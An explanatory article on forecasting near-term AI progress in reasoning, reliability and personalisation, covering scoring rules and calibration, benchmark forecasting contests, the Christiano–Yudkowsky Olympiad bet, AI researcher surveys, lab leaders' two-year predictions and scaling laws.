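# Forecasts of near-term AI progress in reasoning, reliability and personalisation, and how they turned out

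## What a milestone forecast is and how it is scored

Forecasts of near-term AI progress are predictions, usually one to three years ahead, of what AI systems will be able to do. Heads of AI laboratories make them in interviews and essays, researchers make them in surveys, and experienced forecasters make them in tournaments and on public websites. Many concern the same few abilities. In January 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, named reasoning, reliability and personalisation among the milestones for the following two years.

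A milestone is a prediction that an AI system will reach a stated level of ability by a stated date. For example, a forecaster might predict that a model will score 40% on a named test by 31 December. This prediction can fail because it specifies a measure (the test), a threshold (40%) and a date. The forecaster can also name whose published score will decide the result. A prediction that "reasoning will improve" is almost impossible to get wrong, since nearly every new model does better than the last on some problem, and the forecaster has not said which problems count or how much better is enough.

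### Resolution criteria

Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, that decide whether a forecast came true. They are surprisingly hard to write clearly. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell food made from a cultured animal product at a menu price below $100. Near the end of 2021 it was still unclear who had won, because the wording did not settle what counted as a restaurant or as selling "regularly", and an arbiter had to decide. Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities on future events, tries to prevent such disputes. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* require a question's title to match the conditions that resolve it, with the tedious detail in the fine print.

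Questions about AI are especially open to dispute. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide to technical forecasting questions, gives "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most mental work) as an example of a term with too many meanings. It also warns of "trivial pathways", and the 40% question has some. A laboratory might report 41% for a model it has not released. It might let the model try each problem sixteen times and count the best attempt, or run the test in December and publish in January. The question needs a rule for each case before the deadline, because afterwards both sides will know which reading favours them.

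The unreleased model is one example of a wider ambiguity about which event a forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely used in products and from when it has measurable effects on society. Two people can name dates decades apart and both be right if one means the capability and the other means the effects. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it.

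A question with a "by" date can resolve as "yes" on any day before the deadline, but as "no" only after the deadline has passed. A forecast that a system will reach some threshold by the end of 2026 is therefore still open on 4 December 2026 if none has reached it yet, however unlikely it looks.

### The three abilities and the tests for them

Reasoning means solving a problem through several steps that depend on one another, rather than recalling a memorised answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through many such steps before it answers.

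Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds, or reports that it cannot, over repeated and varied attempts. It can lag far behind peak ability. For example, if a system gets each step right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step task without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

Personalisation means adapting a system's behaviour to one user, through settings, memory or access to that user's data. For example, an assistant might plan vegetarian meals for a user who mentioned being vegetarian in an earlier conversation.

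Reasoning is the easiest of the three to turn into a threshold, because mathematics and science problems have answers that a tester can mark. Testing reliability requires many runs of the same task, or a measure such as the time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The right behaviour in personalisation depends on the user, so a question writer has to choose between asking whether a product has a feature and asking whether the feature works well for people, which is harder to check.

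Most thresholds refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another. MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, appeared in 2020, when OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86.4%, and Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have since clustered in the high 80s, a few points apart. A forecast of scores on a saturated benchmark reveals little about the forecaster's skill, since almost any guess in the narrow remaining range will be close.

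A high score can also overstate a system's ability. When researchers removed an answer option from MMLU questions, GPT-4 guessed the missing option 57% of the time, so the questions may have been in its training data. If so, a system may cross a threshold partly by recalling answers.

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts during a test. If a model solves a certain kind of problem on one attempt in five, a harness that allows five independent attempts and recognises a correct one raises its success rate to about 67% without any change to the model. According to Sarma and colleagues, developers often report scores from non-standard prompting, and outside evaluators often get substantially lower ones. They also describe how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, quite different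 from the one it released. A careful question therefore names the model, the harness and the tester as well as the test.

### Points, medians, intervals and probabilities

A point forecast gives a single value, such as "the best score on 31 December will be 40%". It is almost certain to be slightly wrong, and it does not show how wrong the forecaster expects to be. A median is more informative because it is the value the forecaster thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. An interval also shows how widely the forecaster thinks the outcome could vary. An 80% interval from 30% to 55% usually means a 10% chance of a score below 30% and a 10% chance of one above 55%.

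A probability applies to a single yes-or-no event, such as a score reaching 40%. A forecaster whose median is 35% may still give a 30% chance to a score of 40% or more. If the score turns out to be 42%, the median was too low, but the forecaster had not ruled out that result.

Group medians need more care because they hide disagreement. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematics problems, by 2040. Another quarter gave only 30%. Medians also depend on how a question is worded. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two descriptions sound similar.

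### Scoring a probability

Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns the forecast probability into a score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) formally sets out the two most common rules. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- The Brier score is (*p* − *y*)², the squared gap between forecast and outcome. It runs from 0 to 1.
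- The logarithmic score is −log of the probability given to what actually happened: −log *p* if the event occurred, −log(1 − *p*) if it did not. It starts at 0 and has no upper limit.

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Lower is better on both, though some writers reverse the sign.

In an invented example, two forecasters estimate the chance that a model will pass a certain test by December. Anna gives it 10% and Ben gives it 25%. The model passes.

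| | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 | −ln 0.10 = 2.30 |
| Ben | 25% | (0.25 − 1)² = 0.56 | −ln 0.25 = 1.39 |

Anna and Ben both thought the event unlikely, so both score worse than someone who put 50%, who would have a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of 0.69. Ben does better than Anna because he gave the event a higher probability. If the model had failed, Anna would have done better, with a Brier score of 0.01 against Ben's 0.06.

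Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose that Ben believes 25% and the penalty is the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome. His expected penalty is 0.375 if he reports 25% but 0.25 if he reports 0%, so he would do better to hide his doubt. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster cannot change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the honest report is the best one. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when the true belief is the forecaster's unique best report. The Brier and logarithmic scores both qualify.

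The Brier and logarithmic rules treat confident mistakes differently. According to *Scoring Rules*, an online text on forecasting, the logarithmic rule is more sensitive at small probabilities. Had Anna given 1% instead of 10%, her Brier score would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98, while her logarithmic score would have doubled to 4.61. At 0%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

The choice of scoring rule can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% and 90% to two events that both happen, and another gives 25% and 30%. The first has a slightly better average Brier score (0.50 against 0.53) but a much worse average logarithmic score (2.36 against 1.30). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that such reversals between imperfect forecasters can persist no matter how much data is collected. This matters for AI forecasts because several of the notable errors have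 been low probabilities given to events that then happened.

### Calibration and baselines

Anna's poor score does not show that she was a poor forecaster, because events with a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of notes on the subject, gives the example of snow falling on 90% of the days when a forecaster announces a 90% chance of it. A single event cannot establish calibration, because its outcome is compatible with any probability other than 0% or 100%.

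If Anna gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events and is well calibrated, about two of them should happen. Five or more would happen only about 4% of the time, so five would be fair evidence that she is poorly calibrated. But AI milestones are seldom unrelated, because one strong new model can cross several thresholds on the day of its release. Twenty questions about AI may therefore provide little more evidence than a handful of unrelated ones. Calibration is also only part of skill. A forecaster who knows that a fifth of such events occur, and answers 20% every time, will be well calibrated but won't help anyone tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

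Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have no track record to check, and good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to them. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, because those forecasts can be scored soon enough to build a record.

A score also needs something to stand against. A Brier score of 0.02 sounds excellent, but if the events in question happen 2% of the time, anyone who always answers 2% will get it. Two baselines are common in forecasting. "No change" assumes that the latest value will hold. "The trend continues" extends the recent past: if the best score on a test was 20% two years ago and 30% last year, a straight line gives 40% this year. (Growth by a constant ratio gives 45%, so even this baseline involves a choice.)

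These rules are hard to beat. From June to October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered forecasts from 169 people on AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and other subjects, and 38 of its questions had resolved by mid-2025. The organisers report in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that individual participants did not beat either rule. This was partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was more accurate by roughly one standard deviation, with weak evidence that it beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend. AI benchmark scores can double in a year, so for them the trend is probably a harder and more useful baseline than "no change".

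### Who makes the forecasts

Laboratory heads know the most about what is coming because they see unreleased models, internal test results and the budget for the next training run, little of which outsiders see. They also have the most to gain from being believed, since an optimistic forecast helps to attract investment, staff and customers. Sarma and colleagues note that the firms that spend most on AI often make the boldest claims about its arrival, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other and neither is independent confirmation. Laboratory heads can also work to make their own predictions come true. Their forecasts are usually interview remarks without a probability or resolution criteria, which makes them hard to score.

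The researchers who answer surveys understand AI methods and their current weaknesses. They have less at stake in a single answer than a chief executive does, so they have less reason to exaggerate, but also less reason to think hard about the number. People who choose to work in a field may be unusually hopeful about it, and building AI systems is a different skill from estimating the probability of events.

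Superforecasters have that second skill, shown by a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on world events. They stand to gain a good score and the reputation that comes with it. Few are AI specialists. The organisers of the 2022 tournament rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall. Both groups clearly beat a sample of the educated public.

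Online platforms pool forecasts from anyone who chooses to take part. Metaculus rewards accuracy with points and rankings, while prediction markets let people bet, in some cases with real money. These forecasts move within hours of a new model's release, while a survey may take a year to catch up. Sarma and colleagues judge their calibration strong on short-term questions with clear criteria. Participants tend to be people who already follow technology closely. Where money is involved, some may own a stake in an AI company and gain more from shifting public expectations than they lose on the bet. It also takes little money to move the price in a market with few traders.

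## Forecasts of reasoning tests made between 2021 and 2024

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, and his research group opened a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. Two were MATH, a set of free-response problems from mathematics competitions that the group had recently released, and MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. The other two tested image and video recognition. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave a probability distribution for the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark carried a $5,000 prize pool.

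### Steinhardt's contest

The best MATH score when the forecasting began was 6.9%. The forecasters' central estimates were 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for June 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 estimate surprisingly high, since he thought most people would score below 50%. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

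On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts fell due, Google released results for a model called Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH. The forecasters had not expected a score that high until 2025. On MMLU they had predicted 57.1%, and the best result was about 68%. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that both results lay in the far tails of the forecast distributions, meaning that the forecasters had considered them very unlikely. If Google had published a day later, Minerva's score would not have counted, and the MATH forecast would have looked far more accurate.

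Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the video test and somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly classify pictures altered to fool them.

Hypermind's software may have caused part of the miss, because it limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result fell outside his 90% interval because of this limit. But he said that even if he could have entered any distribution for MATH, he would very likely have given a score as high as the actual 50.3% less than a 5% chance.

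Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and a particular interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, using software without Hypermind's limit. They had thought it about 75% likely that the best score in 2026 would be lower than the one reached in 2022.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts of MATH and MMLU results for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares forecasts from several groups with the actual results, which were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt's MATH forecast was slightly too high, with the result at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and his MMLU forecast was slightly too low, with the result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd made similar forecasts on the same date and did a little better. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information. Their range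 for MATH included the result, but the MMLU result was far outside the range they gave.

Hypermind's second miss on MMLU is harder to excuse than the first. Its median was at one point 72.5%, and Steinhardt had calculated that combining two already published methods would give 74.2%. A forecaster who followed the research could have seen that the median was too low without predicting any new methods.

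Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, then Hypermind. The ranking is tentative because he was grading himself on two results and could judge the tournament's forecasts, which were for 2024, only against the trend and newer Metaculus forecasts.

Metaculus also ran a question on the best MATH score by the end of 2024, Barnett's *AI performance on MATH dataset before 2025* (2021). The result was 94.8% and the final community forecast was 95%. That match is weak evidence of foresight, because the question stayed open until 1 January 2025 and participants could update their forecasts as new scores appeared.

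### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament's participants made their forecasts while Minerva's result was new. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages in which they made forecasts, argued with one another and revised. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, a score that Minerva nearly reached that summer. By the last stage, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts substantially. One participant cited the miss in Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating progress.

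The revised forecasts were still too low. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute published the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual results on four tests of AI. One of these, QuALITY, tests the understanding of long texts. Another, the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), is an annual competition in which school students attempt six hard problems. AI systems reached gold-medal level on it in July 2025.

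| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts did better on every row, but they also gave each outcome a probability below 50%. The size of their advantage on the IMO depends on the scoring rule.

| IMO gold by 2025 | Probability given | Brier score | Logarithmic score (natural log) |
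|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95 | −ln 0.023 = 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 | −ln 0.086 = 2.45 |

Both groups have Brier scores close to 1, the worst possible, because their forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% are far from 100%. Near zero, each percentage point changes the score by about 0.02, so the 6.3-point gap between the forecasts produces a difference of only 0.12 in the scores.

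Under the logarithmic rule, the gap between two scores depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. The experts' probability was 3.7 times as high as the other group's, so the scores differed by 1.3, the natural logarithm of 3.7. A forecaster who gave 75% to an event that happened would beat one who gave 20% by the same margin. Under the Brier rule, those two forecasters' scores would differ by 0.58, nearly five times the gap between the tournament's two groups.

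The ratio between the forecasts can matter when money is at stake. Suppose each group had sold tickets that paid $100 if an AI won gold, at the price it thought fair. The superforecasters would have charged $2.30 and the experts $8.60. A buyer who spent $100 would have collected about $4,350 from the superforecasters or about $1,160 from the experts. The difference between 2% and 9% is therefore large for anyone who uses a small probability to decide how much to insure or invest, but small for someone who only wants to know whether the event is more likely than not. The Brier score also treats the difference as small.

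Although the experts were clearly more accurate on AI, the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The superforecasters were closer on some of the questions about other subjects. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

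Individuals also failed to beat simple trend extrapolation across the tournament's questions as a whole, but this does not show that extrapolation would have predicted the AI results better. The IMO had no series of past AI scores to extrapolate. On MATH, a straight line through the best scores from mid-2021 and mid-2022 would have reached about 94% by mid-2023, far above the actual 69.6%.

The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, which is again a large ratio but a small difference in percentage points.

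### The bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Before the tournament began, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two well-known writers on AI risk, had disagreed about the same event. In November 2021 they were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and they looked for a prediction on which they differed. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the competition would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%, which they later treated as exactly 16% (Christiano, 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*).

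Christiano started with a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, then went up to 8% for gold because a contestant can sometimes win gold with only four of the six problems. Some problems that are hard for students are also easy for machines. For example, a program can often solve geometry problems by turning them into equations and working through the algebra. Christiano thought a bronze or silver medal was much more likely than gold, perhaps 20%.

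They agreed that Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit if an AI won gold, and Christiano an eighth of a bit if none did. These amounts are the differences between their base-2 logarithmic scores. Yudkowsky's probability for gold was twice Christiano's, and log₂ 2 is 1. Christiano gave a 92% probability to no gold and Yudkowsky gave 84%, and log₂(92/84) is about 0.13. Christiano stood to lose more because his prediction was more confident.

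The terms left several matters open. Both men had in mind the IMO Grand Challenge, a public target for AI that required developers to release their system openly before the first day of the competition. Yudkowsky called this requirement a foolish obstacle and said he was predicting that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano's 8% was for a system that existed before the July 2025 competition, so one finished that October could have met Yudkowsky's terms but not Christiano's.

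Traders argued over these points in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the site Manifold. Some asked whether a new model could count if it solved the 2024 problems after that competition was over. Others asked whether the system had to work in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. One trader reported that Christiano would concede regardless of whether the system used Lean or ordinary language. The market's rule avoided most of these questions because the market would resolve as "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded.

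In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced a silver-level result, which did not settle the bet. Commenters on *AI achieves silver medal standard* pointed out that its systems had taken up to three days on some problems, far longer than students get, and had not translated the problems into formal language themselves. A year later OpenAI and Google reported gold-level results. One commenter on Christiano's post doubted that the first announcement met the terms, while another thought it met Yudkowsky's wording about technical capability. Christiano confirmed the result, and the market resolved "yes".

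Yudkowsky's forecast was better under either rule, with a Brier score of 0.71 against Christiano's 0.85, but he too had thought gold unlikely. Christiano had said the disagreement mostly tested an intuition about a field he had never worked in, with almost no trend to extrapolate. The Manifold market was closer than either of them. Soon after it opened in 2022, one trader reported pushing its price down from 58% to 40%, which he considered a bargain. These early prices are weak evidence of foresight, because the market was small and its traders did not yet agree on what would count.

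### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation, invites every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals to answer its surveys, whereas contest forecasters and bettors take part on their own initiative. It ran surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier rounds, so the answers can be compared over time.

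A milestone in these surveys is a short description of a task, and respondents estimate when AI will be able to do it. Some give the year in which the chance will reach a given level, such as 50%, while others give the chance that it will happen by a given year. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts fit a smooth curve to these points and then combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, so the published date partly reflects the analysts' choices.

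*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round of a survey, in which 2,778 researchers took part. The forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch, write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician, and download and fine-tune a language model without help. None of these milestones can be late before 2028. Deciding whether one was reached early takes judgement, because the descriptions lack full resolution criteria. For the song, somebody would have to choose the musician, the listeners and how often they must be fooled.

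Mathematics provides the clearest case of a milestone that arrived early, or seemed to. The 2023 survey asked about long-standing unsolved problems "such as a Millennium Prize problem". VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported median forecasts of 27 years, or about 2050, for these problems and 22 years for proving publishable theorems.

AI Impacts carried out the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. According to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the median forecast for solving an unsolved problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems and OpenAI had claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, though mathematicians had not yet validated the proof. If the milestone's description mentions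 a Millennium problem only as an example of a long-standing problem, AI probably reached the milestone 28 years before the median date. If the Millennium problem sets the required difficulty, the result depends on whether mathematicians validate the proof.

The Hungarian news site Portfolio, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that the same survey's median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Between the last two rounds this date moved five years earlier, while the date for the mathematics problem apparently moved about four years later. By 2024 researchers expected machines to surpass people at everything about twelve years before a machine solved one famous problem. These answers are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, since people might also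 fail to solve the problem. The mismatch suggests that many respondents gave the mathematics question little thought.

The sample may also have lowered the forecasts. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 round, and about 10% of recipients replied. After removing people invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the conferences and journals AI Impacts used to build its list. These researchers were also the most likely to have seen unreleased models.

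### Why the forecasts were too low

New training and prompting methods explain the largest forecasting error fairly well. In the summer of 2021, the published MATH results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without two techniques that soon became common. These were chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its steps before it answers, and majority voting, in which it solves a problem many times and submits the most frequent answer. Minerva used both, along with extra training on mathematical text, and raised the best score from about 7% to 50%. Forecasters who made new predictions after seeing that jump predicted MATH scores much more accurately the following year.

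The methods mattered less on MMLU. GPT-4 set the 2023 record with an ordinary prompt containing five worked examples, and Steinhardt attributed the gain mainly to the model's scale. Companies were spending more to train larger models on more data, so a forecaster who underestimated their budgets would have underestimated the scores.

His estimate for MATH suggests that methods and spending both mattered. He attributed about 18 points of improvement between mid-2022 and mid-2023 to the following sources:

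- 8 points from training the model on its own correct step-by-step solutions
- 5 points from a larger model
- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and its training data
- 2 points from more training data
- minus 1 point from less specialised training in mathematics

On these figures, better methods contributed about 12 points and greater scale about 7. Steinhardt called the breakdown a guess, and OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4 for others to check it. A direct test of the spending explanation would compare the budgets forecasters expected with what companies spent. Steinhardt's contest included two questions about computing use, but he left them out of his reviews.

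Todd says that forecasters, himself included, have misread low scores. He argues that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a forecaster who adds two points a year will quickly fall behind. This explains only part of why the MATH forecast was too low. The 2022 forecast of 12.7% already allowed for nearly a doubling from 6.9%, but the actual score was more than seven times 6.9%.

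Habits formed on slow-moving questions plausibly explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. Most events that people forecast in tournaments do not happen by the deadline, so forecasters learn to start from a low probability. The tournament's results on AI and climate technology fit this explanation. But such habits do not explain why the AI experts also gave low probabilities, or why Samotsvety, whose members followed AI closely, was surprised in 2022.

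Earlier forecasts are also evidence against a general tendency to underestimate AI progress. In 2019, the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the 69 that had resolved clearly by June 2023. It also cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters were biased towards expecting faster progress than occurred. If so, forecasters expected slightly too much from AI until shortly before Steinhardt's contest opened.

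## Lab leaders' two-year lists of 2023 and January 2024

Unlike the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, heads of AI laboratories usually made their predictions in conversation, without numbers. On 11 January 2024 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, released a podcast episode in which he asked Sam Altman what the key milestones of the next two years would be. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* quotes the answer, which had five parts:

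- AI systems would take in and produce speech and images, and "eventually" video.
- They would reason better. Altman thought this might be the most important area, because GPT-4 could reason "in only extremely limited ways".
- They would become more reliable. If someone asked GPT-4 the same question 10,000 times, he said, one answer would probably be pretty good, but the model could not always tell which. Users wanted the best of the 10,000 every time.
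- Users would be able to choose different styles and different sets of assumptions.
- A system would be able to use a person's own data, such as email, a calendar and preferences about booking appointments.

The deadline is also uncertain, because the two years could run from the conversation's recording or its release. According to Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024), the two men recorded it before OpenAI's board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. Two years from the recording ended by the middle of November 2025, and two years from the release ended on 11 January 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so that model counts only under the later deadline.

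Altman also predicted less than some reports suggested. He named areas in which improvement would be important but did not say how much improvement there would be. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says rapid impact of AI on the job* reported that he had predicted milestones would be reached in these areas. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will have video functionality and more accuracy in future versions* presented the list as a description of GPT-5 and reported that Altman had said the new model would solve the reliability problem. In the remarks it quotes, Altman does not mention GPT-5, and he calls an increase in reliability "important" without promising a solution.

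### Similar statements from 2023

In March 2023, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, where language models would be in a year or two. Sutskever called reliability the "single biggest obstacle" to making the models truly useful, according to the transcript edited by Thompson (2023), *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He wanted models to ask for clarification when necessary and to admit when they did not know something, and he expected "a lot of that in the next two years", or by March 2025.

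Sutskever's example was the summary of a long document, which is much more useful if the reader can be sure that it contains every important point. This is close to a test, because people could mark the important points in a set of documents and count how many the summaries leave out, but he did not say how few omissions would be enough. NVIDIA's own account of the talk, *AI Opener* (2023), reports his remarks on reliability but omits the two-year horizon.

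Sutskever was more tentative about reasoning. He said the concept was not very well defined and that asking a model to think out loud already helped a great deal. He thought it fairly likely that ordinary progress would bring further gains. Later that year, Altman mentioned reasoning before reliability.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a broader prediction in August 2023. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said that in "two or three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026, there could be a model that seemed like a "generally well-educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so. The word "could" makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. The standard is also loose, since a generous judge might have said that GPT-4 already met it, while a demanding one might have spent the hour looking for mistakes that no educated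 person would make.

When the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, interviewed Amodei again in early 2026 (*Dario Amodei*), Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is large for a forecast made two or three years ahead, because a model that arrived two years late would have taken about twice as long as predicted.

In his November 2023 essay *AI is about to completely change how you use computers*, Gates had predicted that within five years people would no longer need different applications for different tasks. They would tell a device in everyday language what they wanted, and an agent, a program that acts on a user's behalf, would respond using a detailed knowledge of their life. The prediction, which remains open until November 2028, largely overlaps with the last two items on Altman's list but allows more than twice as long.

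### What a laboratory head can know in advance

Part of a lab leader's two-year forecast, such as a prediction that next year's models will reason better, may describe results the lab already has. Sutskever told Huang that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 more than six months before its release, perhaps eight. For much of that time, OpenAI's staff could test a model that outsiders had not seen.

However, someone can know about a project without knowing when it will be ready. Tom's Guide reported at the time of the Gates interview that OpenAI had started training GPT-5 the year before, but the company did not release a model under that name until August 2025.

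Laboratory heads also know how much computing power they plan to buy, because they have to order chips and data centres well in advance. According to Axios, which gives no date for this, Altman told Gates that he expected systems with 100,000 or even a million times the computing power of GPT-4. In his talk with Sutskever, Huang roughly estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown about a millionfold in ten years, which is a factor of four each year, or 16 in two years. At that pace, a 100,000-fold increase would take more than eight years, so Altman's figure probably has little to do with his two-year list.

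Researchers estimate what a 16-fold increase would achieve by using scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to earlier training runs. They relate a model's error to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. The error is usually the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word or word fragment in a text. The loss is the logarithmic score from forecasting, applied to the actual next word and averaged over many predictions.

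OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) used the formula

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing power grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however much computing power the company used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. If *b* were −0.05, for example, a 16-fold increase in computing power would reduce the first term by about 13%.

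OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, the company predicted the model's final loss on some of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data, without using any partial results from the training run. The prediction was very close.

Customers cannot infer from a lower loss what a model can do, so OpenAI also tried to predict GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that a computer can mark by running the answers. It extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI said that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse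 than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI tested its own method and chose which tests to publish.

The method worked where smaller models already solved a problem occasionally. OpenAI averaged the logarithm of the success rate, so a rise from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 counted as much as a rise from one in ten to certainty. In 2023, Amodei told Patel about a similar pattern, in which a model's chance of getting a sum right may climb from one in a million to one in 1,000 long before anyone sees it answer correctly. If researchers record only right and wrong answers, the ability seems to appear suddenly.

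Tasks with many steps can produce the same effect. If a task takes 20 steps and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it will succeed about 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a long period of near-total failure on the whole task, followed by rapid gains.

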